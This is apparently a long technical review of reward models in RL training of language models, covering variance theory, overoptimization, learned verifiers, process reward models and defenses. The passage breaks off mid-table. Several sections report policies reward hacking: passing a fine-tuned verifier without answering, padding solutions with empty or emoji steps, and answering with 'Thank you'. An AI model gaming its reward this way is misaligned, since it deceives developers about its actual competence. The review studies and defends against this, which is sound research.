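*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest theoretical case for finer grading. It defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of output pairs that the model ranks in the right order. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, but the size of a policy update depends on that distance. The paper measures the spread by the reward variance, which is the average squared distance between an output's reward and the mean reward for that prompt, over the outputs the policy is likely to write.

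Their main theorem gives a minimum time t for the policy's expected reward to rise by a chosen amount:

t ≥ C · V^(−1/3)

where V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over prompts. C depends on the chosen amount, the drift penalty, the output length and the network. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long. The bound holds for the true reward as well as the one used in training. It says only that low variance makes learning slow, and high variance doesn't guarantee that learning will be fast or go in the right direction.

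The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps. A second theorem also assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible output. In that setting, a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy because it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. An almost completely inaccurate model improves the policy quickly because it scores one good output far above the rest, even though it misorders most outputs.

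Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with general chat prompts. They treated an existing reward model as the true reward and trained other reward models to imitate its rankings. They also compressed the true reward so that it ranked outputs in the same order but with smaller differences between their scores.

| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs |
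|---|---|---|
| model trained on the policy's own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| model trained on outputs from an existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| true reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| true reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned model even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy, though across only a handful of reward functions. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could start to fall.

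This might explain how CodeScaler's score could train a policy well despite disagreeing with the tests on 12% of pairs. But the theorem supports finer grading over pass/fail verdicts mainly on problems that the policy almost never or almost always solves. A pass/fail reward has variance p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, and no reward between 0 and 1 with the same average can have more. A graded score can have more variance only if its average is different, as on a problem where nearly every program fails but some get intermediate scores.

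GRPO weakens the effect further because it divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any uniform compression of the scores. This leaves only a possible gain in speed. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with partial credit, which led to faster early progress in their main comparison but the same final performance.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Better judgment and finer grading can be clearly distinguished in code. If the expected outputs are right, a test suite never rejects a correct program, so every failing program is wrong. Ranking the failing programs is therefore only finer grading, since there are no verdicts to correct among them. The verifier's only mistakes are incorrect programs that pass, and to correct them, a score must be able to rate a passing program as low as a failing one.

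A developer could train several copies of one policy with the same amount of compute on hard problems with thin test suites, then evaluate each copy on a much stricter set of tests.

| Training reward | What a gain over the verdict would indicate |
|---|---|
| verdict, with uniform groups replaced | uniform groups were wasting compute |
| verdict, with failures ranked by the score | finer grading helps |
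| the same, with scores shuffled among the failures | any variation helps, even if it is random |
| verdict, with the score free to mark down passes | better judgment helps |
| verdict from a much larger suite | the thin tests were doing harm |

The last run matters because a score can't correct a problem that the run doesn't have. Repeating the comparison with groups of 64 would be another check, because larger groups are less often uniform, so a gain from breaking ties should shrink. Each run would also need several seeds. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of one point, five seeds per reward would give each difference a standard error of about 0.6 points.

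Wu and colleagues have come closest to separating better judgment from finer grading, in work on software-engineering agents. They had Qwen3-14B compare its own attempts, then used those comparisons to grade only the failures, only the passes, or both, in separate versions. They also ran a control with random rewards.

| Added reward | Tasks solved, one attempt | Tasks solved, three attempts |
|---|---|---|
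| none | 31.0% | 45.0% |
| random | 30.9% | 42.8% |
| passes graded | 32.0% | 44.0% |
| failures graded | 33.2% | 46.6% |
| both graded | 33.1% | 44.6% |

Grading failures helped most, and grading passes too added nothing. How the method turned rankings into rewards also mattered. When Wu and colleagues removed the steps that ignored small differences and smoothed larger ones, the result fell from 33.2% to 32.0%, a loss of about half the gain.

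This is evidence that grading failures provides useful information, but it barely tests whether better judgment helps. The policy compared its passing attempts for efficiency and tidiness, not hidden errors, and no passing attempt could rank below a failing one. The results average three evaluations of what appears to be a single training run per version. Wu and colleagues also didn't separate groups in which every attempt failed from failures in mixed groups.

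HERO's ablation also showed an advantage from grading failed answers, but its mathematics checker rejected many correct answers, so the gain could have come from better judgment or from finer grading. No published study appears to have used a score fitted to thin tests to lower the rewards of passing programs and compared the result with training on better tests.

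## Whether a learned score stays accurate while a policy trains against it

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set applies only to outputs like those in the set, and training changes the policy's outputs. The policy produces more of whatever earned a high score, so its outputs shift toward those whose scores are too high, including kinds that were initially too rare to appear in any test.

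Choosing outputs by their score can expose a reward model's rare errors, even without training. Suppose a reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 outputs sensibly but gives its highest score to the remaining one, which is wrong. A test would put its error rate at 0.1%. If a developer samples eight outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, it will be one of these misscored outputs 0.8% of the time. That rises to 10% with 100 samples and 63% with 1,000. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because each time a bad output earns a high score, the policy becomes more likely to produce another.

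### Overoptimization against a stand-in for the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality throughout training would have required a huge number of human ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each small model, either with PPO or by picking the best of n samples, and recorded the scores from both the small model and the gold model.

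The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one. (KL divergence measures how much two distributions over outputs differ.) With the starting policy's score set to zero, the curves are

best of n: R = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

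where α describes the early gain and β how fast it erodes. Under the first formula the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at zero at twice that distance. Under the second it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back at zero about 2.7 times as far out. The team chose the first formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models delayed the fall. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every reward model size, while β shrank steadily as size increased. More data also helped, though less regularly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Using four times as much data gave a substantial improvement, but making four passes over the same data gave none.

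Gao and colleagues found some support for fixed tests, though they call the evidence weak. Reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons tended to perform equally well when picking the best of 1,000 samples, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. But these models all shared an architecture and a source of labels, so a fixed test may rank similar models correctly and still fail to compare models built in different ways.

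Ordinary noise can't explain why the gold score falls. If the learned score equals the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed, then each extra point of score brings on average

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points of true reward. With equal variances half of every gain is real, and the true reward never declines. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to errors that appear as the policy leaves the data on which the reward model was fitted. For smoothing, this is an awkward trade. Averaging over many test suites removes noise from the verdicts, but the learned score that does the averaging can bring in errors of the more damaging kind.

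Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of data can carry a policy. With M comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Once the drift K passes log M, more drift brings no gain and risks overoptimization. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by only 41%. The formula very closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Those experiments used best-of-n selection and a reweighting of the starting policy, so it is unclear how well the formula describes PPO or GRPO.

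### Learned answer checkers in mathematics

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested this more directly for RLVR. They measured several mathematics verifiers on fixed answers and then trained policies with them. The learned verifiers compared an answer with the reference and returned pass or fail, so the experiment tests whether learned judgment stays accurate during training, but not whether graded scores do.

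In each learned setup, the rule-based checker went first, and the model judged only the answers that the rules had rejected. Three of the models were generative, meaning that they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict: a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after the team fine-tuned it for verification, and general-verifier, which another team had fine-tuned. The fourth, a 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), was discriminative, meaning that it gave its verdict directly.

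The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of mostly competition problems. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o judged the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions to estimate the true reward. GPT-4o's labels had agreed closely with human labels in an earlier check.

| Verifier | Accepted answers that were correct | Correct answers accepted | Reward parts from GPT-4o's estimate | Average after training | AIME 2024 |
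|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 99.5% | 93.5% | no | 55.0 | 15.3 |
| Rules, then untrained model | 98.6% | 96.8% | no | 57.3 | 20.4 |
| Rules, then fine-tuned model | 98.3% | 97.3% | near step 450 | 55.6 | 17.8 |
| Rules, then general-verifier | 99.4% | 98.7% | none reported | 57.0 | 18.4 |
| Rules, then xVerify | 99.2% | 97.7% | no | not reported | 21.7 |

On the fixed DeepScaleR test, shown in the first two columns of figures, the untrained and fine-tuned models scored almost the same. On answers that the rules had rejected, the fine-tuned model was clearly better. Averaged over four datasets, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, against 49% for the untrained model, and was also right more often when it accepted an answer. But when a policy trained against the fine-tuned model, the reward it gave rose sharply around step 450 while GPT-4o's estimate did not, and that estimate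 later fell steeply. The policy had learned to write outputs that the fine-tuned model accepted but that did not answer the question.

This is less surprising given the sample sizes. The fixed test contained 8,000 answers across all four datasets, slightly fewer than the 8,192 outputs the policy wrote in a single training step. By step 450, the policy had written about 3.7 million outputs. An output that occurs once in 100,000 samples would probably be missing from the test, but it would have appeared about 37 times in training even if it never became more frequent.

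Applying the rules first offered no protection here. The rules reject almost every wrong answer, but those answers then go to the model, so the pair accepts about as many wrong answers as the model would alone. The arrangement does prevent the model from rejecting correct answers that the rules recognised. HERO's limits, by contrast, prevent a learned score from raising a failure to the level of a pass.

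The same fine-tuned verifier failed on two more datasets. On Skywork-OR1, also mathematics, its reward diverged from GPT-4o's estimate at about step 400, and the policy's best average was 55.5, compared with 58.7 when training with the rules alone and 60.6 with general-verifier. On WebInstruct-Verified, a set of general science questions, the reward diverged near step 200. That policy scored 35.9% on a graduate-level science test, slightly below its 36.4% before training, compared with 41.4% when training with the rules alone and 45.0% with general-verifier.

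Huang and colleagues recommend discriminative verifiers because xVerify's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's estimate throughout. The recommendation is sensible but rests on one run, and xVerify differed from the fine-tuned model in more than the form of its verdict. It was twice as large, and its roughly 43,000 training examples covered many generators and benchmarks, whereas the fine-tuned model had learned from about 20,000 examples on 1,000 questions. General-verifier was also generative and fine-tuned, but had no reported exploitation. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds that discriminative models in particular struggle with unfamiliar domains, difficulty levels and formats.

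Deliberate attempts to mislead the untrained model often succeeded, so its good run does not prove it safe. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find the same flaws. Learned scores for whole programs can fail in a similar way, as a rival reward model did in CodeScaler's tests. Policies have also exploited scores for single reasoning steps.

### Stronger policies make mistakes that are harder to catch

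A verifier can lose accuracy even if the policy never learns to exploit it. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models as both generators and verifiers on 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 others, without giving the verifiers reference answers. The drop mentioned earlier comes from this experiment, in which Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B.

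Youden's J can't exceed the share of wrong outputs that a verifier catches. Even if this verifier had accepted every correct solution, its J would have fallen from 0.68 to 0.17.

Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that weak generators contradict themselves or make visible mistakes, while a strong generator that misses a case early on carries the mistake through consistently. On hard mathematics problems, using a more capable verifier stopped helping once the average of the two accuracy rates (for correct and for wrong solutions) reached about 65%, which corresponds to a J of 0.30. For checking solutions by strong generators, GPT-4o was little more useful than a 7-billion-parameter model.

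This compares separate, finished models, so it doesn't show that a verifier declines by the same amount as one policy improves. Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. But they measured how far a policy can move before the score becomes misleading, while Zhou and colleagues measured how easily a verifier can detect its mistakes. Both findings could be right, because a reward model might remain usable over the same amount of drift from a stronger policy and still give it a weaker signal from the first step.

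Rule-based checkers err in the opposite direction, by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues found that they rejected more correct answers as the generator got stronger, because problems that only strong models solve tend to have answers in more complicated forms.

### Large gains offline, small gains in training

On a fixed set of mathematics answers, most xVerify models judged about 96% correctly, compared with 87% for the rule-based Math-Verify. Over all question types, including multiple choice, the figures were about 97% and 66%. But Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify beat Math-Verify by only 0.8 points when used as a training reward.

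This is probably partly because the policy adapts. Math-Verify loses many points offline because it can't find or parse an answer, and Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained with it learned to put their answers in the box it extracts from. Training therefore removes some of the errors that the better verifier was built to avoid. The remaining rejections mostly slow learning down, as the experiments with random noise suggested.

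*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gain, but mostly on one benchmark. Its small model, also called TinyV, checks only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. With TinyV, Qwen2.5-7B's average over four benchmarks rose by 2.6 points. Its score rose by 10 points on HardVerify-Math, the team's own set of hard-to-check problems, which accounts for 2.5 points of the average gain. Scores on the other three benchmarks changed by between −1.2 and +1.0 points. Those three may understate the benefit, since the team graded them with a rule-based checker that can itself reject correct answers.

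Judging by the training logs, TinyV probably helped by accepting correct outputs that the rule-based checker rejected. Early in training, the checker found no correct output for 50% of the prompts, while two larger language models found none for 35%. So for about 15% of prompts, the policy had solved the problem but learned nothing from it. The gap narrowed later in training.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also finds that a strong model-based verifier matters most when the training answers are hard to check. So offline accuracy does matter. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. A fixed test can rule out a bad verifier, but it is little help in predicting which of the good ones will train the better policy.

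### Defenses

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defense against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, and each covered just one task or a few models.

The simplest defense is to stop training before the true reward falls. This requires a reliable measure of the true reward, which is easier to get for code than for chat because a developer can run a stricter test suite on a sample of outputs at every checkpoint. But early stopping only preserves the gains the policy has already made. Huang and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each mathematics run, which is equivalent to stopping each run at the best point in hindsight. Policies trained with the exploited verifier still scored only 0.6 points above those trained with the rules alone on DeepScaleR, and 3.2 points below them on Skywork-OR1.

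Gao and colleagues varied the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, and found that the penalty did no better than stopping early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whether or not a penalty had slowed it down. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also noticed that PPO's built-in limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but could not explain why. Gupta and Joshi note that with a penalty, random errors in the reward lower the final accuracy instead of only slowing learning. Huang and colleagues used no penalty, so we can't tell whether one would have helped in their collapsed runs.

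Refitting the reward model on the policy's new outputs addresses the cause more directly. Gao and colleagues did not test it, but they extended their formula to k rounds of refitting, spread evenly over the same total distance:

R = d (α − β log d + β log k)

The gold score is βd at the distance where a single reward model reaches its peak, so k rounds would multiply it by 1 + log k, which is 2.4 for four rounds. This is surely optimistic, because the derivation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances simply add up. Gao and colleagues also expect the formula to break down when the rounds become short. An experiment by Razin and colleagues offers some indirect support, since a reward model trained on the policy's own outputs ranked them more accurately than one trained on existing data.

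Refitting a reward model for code needs no new human labels, because the tests can label the policy's latest programs. These labels correct the score when the policy has found programs that the reward model overrates and the tests reject, but if the tests also accept those programs, the labels match the inflated score and refitting doesn't fix it.

Refitting also tends to fix only the errors included in the new training data. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge retrained on wrong outputs it was known to accept. Over ten GRPO runs, the median number of false positives fell from 168 to 40, and the retraining prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. The retrained judge still accepted other, similar wrong outputs.

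A developer can also use a trusted verifier for some of the training steps. Gupta and Joshi report that in arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using an error-free verifier on every tenth step was enough to delay learning where it would otherwise have plateaued. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the policy still produced the rewarded trigger. The faulty verifiers in these experiments were rules with built-in errors, so the right proportion of trusted steps for a learned score is unknown.

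Ensembles are the remaining option. A developer trains several reward models and uses their average score, or, more cautiously, the lowest. Aouad and colleagues cite work on human preferences in which ensembles and cautious scoring reduced overoptimization. For language-model judges of correctness, Gupta and Joshi found no test of combined judges inside reinforcement learning, and the overlap between judges' errors is discouraging. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ, then n judges are worth

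n / (1 + (n − 1) ρ)

independent ones. The nine frontier models that amounted to about two votes would have a correlation of 0.44 by this formula, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3. Taking the lowest score is stricter than averaging, because a bad output must then fool every member. But reward models fitted to the same test suites are likely to share the suites' blind spots, and then even the lowest score is too high.

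## Scores for single reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each reasoning step, which gives the policy more detailed feedback than a single final verdict but also more scores to exploit. Most of the research is on mathematics, where a developer can split a written solution at its line breaks and check the final answer by rule.

### Step labels from final verdicts

People can label steps by hand, but this is expensive and the labels are sometimes wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, the best-known human-labelled set, contain errors. Many developers therefore derive each step's label from the verifier's pass/fail results on continuations from that step.

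In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Qwen2-7B-Instruct write 16 solutions to each training question and kept the questions that got both right and wrong answers. The same model then wrote eight continuations from the end of each step. The researchers labelled a step correct if any of its continuations reached the right answer.

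Suppose a continuation from a given reasoning step passes the verifier with probability q. A single verdict is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 when q = 0.5. The share of passes among eight continuations has the same average but a standard deviation of 0.18. A process reward model fitted to such shares also averages over similar steps in other solutions. Its score for a step is therefore a smoothed verdict that estimates how often the solution will pass, given the steps so far.

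The "any of eight" label is much more generous. It equals 1 with probability

1 − (1 − q)⁸

which is 34% at q = 0.05, 90% at q = 0.25 and over 99% at q = 0.5. Under cross-entropy, the best-fitting score is this probability, not q. A bad step that cuts the chance of success from 90% to 25% barely lowers the score.

Either kind of label also depends on the model that writes the continuations. A strong model may recover from a wrong step, and a weak one may fail after a correct step. The method takes a lot of compute, too. For a ten-step solution, sampling eight continuations after each of the first nine steps generates about as much text as 36 full solutions.

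### Correct steps and useful steps

Liu and colleagues distinguish step labels that measure correctness from those that measure a step's expected contribution to the final answer. For example, restating the question is correct but contributes nothing, while a wrong guess may help if it leads the policy to rule out a case.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step reward should measure neither correctness nor the chance of success, but the change in that chance:

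A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the chance of success before a step, and Q(s, a) is the chance after it. Suppose one step lowers the chance from 0.60 to 0.55, and a step in a different solution raises it from 0.20 to 0.40. A reward based on Q gives the harmful step the higher score because its solution was already more likely to succeed. A reward based on the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), gives the steps −0.05 and +0.20.

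The chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues call this model the prover and recommend one that differs from the policy. If the policy is its own prover, the step rewards push it in the same direction, on average, as the verdicts already do. A very weak prover always fails and a very strong one always succeeds, so the chance of success stays the same even when a step makes progress.

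One way to get a suitable prover is to give the policy several attempts and count a success if any of them is right. The table shows how much credit a step gets if it raises the policy's own chance of success from 5% to 10%.

| Attempts | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 64 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

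The eight-attempt prover magnifies progress on hard problems but is nearly useless on easier ones, where a step that raises the single-attempt success rate from 50% to 60% scores only 0.003. When the policy writes the continuations, the "any of eight" label estimates this prover's success rate.

In training, Setlur and colleagues weight each step by its Q-value under the policy plus a multiple of its advantage under the prover. Each step gets credit only for its own progress. If it also got credit for all later progress, the intermediate terms would cancel, as in potential-based shaping, and the prover would make no difference on average. Their design gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged so that the prover can influence the policy. As a result, the policy may come to favour steps that help the prover more than they help the policy.

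Setlur and colleagues report that training Gemma 2 models with step-level rewards gave over 6% higher accuracy than training on outcome rewards, and reached the same accuracy with a sixth to a fifth of the samples. Earlier process reward models with automatic labels had improved accuracy by only 1% to 2%.

### How a policy learned to write empty steps

Gao and colleagues tested what learned scores add to a pass/fail verdict. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO for five epochs and evaluated it on MATH, a set of competition problems. A correct answer earned 5 points. In separate runs, they added either the score of an outcome reward model or the sum of a process reward model's step scores, each between 0 and 1.

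| Reward | Most probable answer | Sampled answer |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| verdict | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| verdict + outcome score | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| verdict + step scores (after epoch 1) | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| verdict + normalised step scores (after epoch 2) | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| verdict + normalised step scores (after epoch 5) | 12.36% | 12.84% |

The outcome score had almost no effect. Gao and colleagues suggest that it contained no information beyond the verdict, which agrees with the earlier inequality for exact verdicts.

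Training on the step scores made the policy collapse within one epoch. Its solutions grew longer and split into more steps, many of them a single word or an emoji. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98 although they contained no mathematics. Later steps like "ready" and "nothing" scored only 0.12 and 0.13, but these still added to the total, which reached 146, while a correct answer was worth 5. Normalising the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the collapse.

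The process reward model did give the emptiest steps low scores. The damage came from adding up the scores, which are never negative, so even an empty step raises the total. If a solution's five steps score 0.90, 0.80, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.95, they total 4.25, and a correct answer adds 5 points to make 9.25. A wrong solution with the same five scores earns more than that once it has 26 extra empty steps worth 0.2 each.

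Gao and colleagues tested two corrections for padding, subtracting a fixed penalty per step and dividing by the number of steps, on solutions they had deliberately padded. With each correction, some padded solutions still scored higher than the originals.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs that limit the total. Let sₖ be the score of step k and K the number of steps. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets anything positive to zero:

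rₖ = min(sₖ − η, 0)

Good steps earn nothing and bad steps cost something, so padding can't raise the total. Delta subtracts the next step's score from each score and drops the last one, since the verdict already covers the final step:

rₖ = sₖ − sₖ₊₁ for k < K − 1, with r_{K−1} = s_{K−1} and r_K = 0

For five steps, the total is

(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + (s₃ − s₄) + s₄ = s₁

All the later scores cancel, so the total can't exceed 1, no matter how many steps the policy writes. The table applies both repairs to the example, then adds ten empty steps worth 0.2 each before the last step.

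| Reward | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total | Total with padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| raw scores | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 4.25 | 6.25 |
| Clip, η = 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −6.10 |
| Delta | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Delta gives a step a larger reward when the next step scores lower, the reverse of rewarding progress. However, PPO credits a step with all the rewards from that point on, and these add up to the step's own score. Step 2, for example, gets −0.10 + 0.20 + 0.70 = 0.80. Each step is therefore credited with its own score, without the scores of later steps added in.

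Delta differs slightly from potential-based shaping, in which the total added reward depends only on the prompt. Delta's added rewards sum to s₁, which the policy can raise by writing an opening step that the reward model scores highly. This can add at most one point, compared with five for a correct answer.

Both repairs prevented the collapse. Accuracy on the most probable answer was 30.30% with Clip alone, 30.68% with Delta alone and 31.44% with both, compared with 30.58% for the verdict. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the combination beat the verdict on MATH by an average of 0.4 points on the most probable answer and 1.2 points on sampled answers. These gains are small for the compute needed to label the steps. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts changed by less than half a point, so the step scores seem to have made the policies slightly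 more consistent without helping them solve new problems.

### PRIME: refitting the step scores during training

Refitting a reward model during training can counter overoptimization, but a process reward model normally needs new labels for the reasoning steps for each refit. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents PRIME, a method that avoids these labels by refitting the model at every training step from pass/fail verdicts alone.

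Their reward model is an ordinary language model, π_φ, which they compare with a frozen copy of the starting policy, π_ref. The score of a whole solution y is

r(y) = β log( π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) )

with β = 0.05. Cui and colleagues fit this score to verdicts by cross-entropy, as for any outcome reward model. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum, with one term for each token:

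r(yₜ) = β log( π_φ(yₜ | y₍<t₎) / π_ref(yₜ | y₍<t₎) )

These terms are the token rewards. If π_φ gives a token twice the probability that π_ref does, its reward is about 0.035. A solution with 58 such tokens, and equal probabilities under both models for the rest, has a raw score of 2, which corresponds to a predicted 88% chance of passing.

The token rewards are also summed, but padding doesn't automatically raise the total, because a token can earn a negative reward and the total is fitted to predict the verdict. If the policy learns to pad wrong solutions, the next refit lowers the score of padding, though like any refit it works only where the verdicts are right.

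*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced the idea of taking token rewards from an outcome model. In its experiments, adding step labels derived from continuations did not improve results further, so the pass/fail verdicts may already contain most of the useful information in those labels.

Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, adding the token rewards to the verdict (for code, the share of tests passed). The model initially averaged 28.8% over seven benchmarks. After 240 steps, it averaged 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% when the same algorithm ran without token rewards. PRIME scored higher on six of the seven and tied on the other. It was still 3.7% ahead in a run of 800 steps. Each step took 28% longer with PRIME, but it needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward.

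Cui and colleagues trained a process reward model on 500,000 extra solutions, then kept it fixed while they trained the policy. Its accuracy started high but fell steadily. When they instead refitted the reward models during policy training, accuracy rose. They got the best results by starting the reward model as a copy of the policy, which made every token's reward zero at first.

Cui and colleagues also filtered out prompts that were too easy or too hard for the policy, so the token rewards worked mainly in groups with mixed verdicts. The gain therefore probably came from spreading credit over tokens, not from breaking ties in groups with uniform verdicts. Most of the gain disappeared when they used the same model's predictions as a baseline, which is safer because it can't change the target of training.

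Later papers question PRIME's token rewards. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis that such rewards fit their training data as well as explicit step scores but often generalise poorly. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) starts from the same model as PRIME and reports better results with token rewards taken from a fixed model trained on step labels. It attributes the difference to PRIME having to learn its rewards from final verdicts during the run.

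### PURE: taking the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, kept a fixed process reward model but changed how its scores add up. When developers use such a model to choose among finished solutions, they usually judge each solution by its worst step, since one error can spoil an argument. Cheng and colleagues train the policy on the same quantity, in a method called PURE. If w is the worst step of a solution with n steps, the credit for step t is

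Gₜ = min(sₜ, …, sₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

In the five-step example, step 4 has the lowest score, so the first four steps each get a credit of 0.70 and the last gets zero. Adding ten empty steps that score 0.2 each would lower that credit from 0.70 to 0.20, so the policy is penalized for padding.

To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight and then sum as usual:

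sᵢ* = sᵢ · e^(−sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−sⱼ/T)

As T approaches zero, all the weight goes to the worst step. At the paper's value of T = 0.1, the example's total is 0.76, close to the true minimum of 0.70.

The process reward model was trained on PRM800K and the policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. One set of runs used only verdicts, another used only step scores, and a third used step scores for every problem and verdicts for a tenth of them. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

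| Policy | Before training | Verdicts | Step scores | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Step scores alone did about as well as verdicts, and reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 with around 30% as many training steps. Combining the two worked best for all three policies. The combination's largest lead over verdicts was 5.0 points, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That lead is fragile, because 4.5 of the points come from solving nine more problems on AMC23, which has only 40. The 3.8-point lead for Qwen2.5-7B is spread more evenly across the tests. All the figures are for the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show any later decline.

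With ordinary summing of step scores, training collapsed at its 25th step, even when the policy also received pass/fail verdicts. The process reward model scored steps that planned a solution higher than steps that carried it out, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything.

Scoring a solution by its worst step delayed exploitation, but the policy eventually found a way to cheat in every run that relied on step scores alone. In one run, the verdicts (which Cheng and colleagues recorded but did not use) fell sharply around training step 270 while the step scores kept rising. The policy was answering mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model processes text from left to right, so it scores a harmless opening before it can detect that nothing follows. The worst-step rule does not penalise these answers because they contain no real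 steps that could receive a low score.

Verdicts on a tenth of the problems were enough to stop this. However, a combined run collapsed for a different reason when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores. At step 361, long, highly repetitive solutions began to reach correct answers, so the verifier passed them, and training collapsed within five updates. The step scores might have caught the repetition, but the reward model's training data contained no such text.

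### VeriGate: step scores only when every output fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the process reward model only for groups in which every output fails, and applies ordinary GRPO to the pass/fail verdicts for all other groups. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct generated eight outputs per prompt, all eight failed on 45.6% of the MATH prompts initially and on 39.9% after one epoch of ordinary training.

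In the groups where every output fails, each step gets the sum of its own score and all later ones, normalised over every step in the group:

cᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ + sᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ + … + sᵢ,ₛ

Aᵢⱼ = (cᵢⱼ − c̄) / σ(c)

where i is the solution, j the step and S the number of steps in that solution. This formula has a flaw if the scores are probabilities, which are always positive. Suppose every solution in a group has five steps and every step scores 0.5. The sums are then 2.5, 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, so the opening step gets an advantage of +1.41 and the last step −1.41, although all five are equally good. Longer solutions also have larger sums, which brings back the incentive to pad. *DeepSeekMath* avoids the bias towards early steps by normalising the scores before summing them.

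The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. "Step scores as outcome reward" means that the reward for a whole solution is the product of its step scores.

| Reward | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
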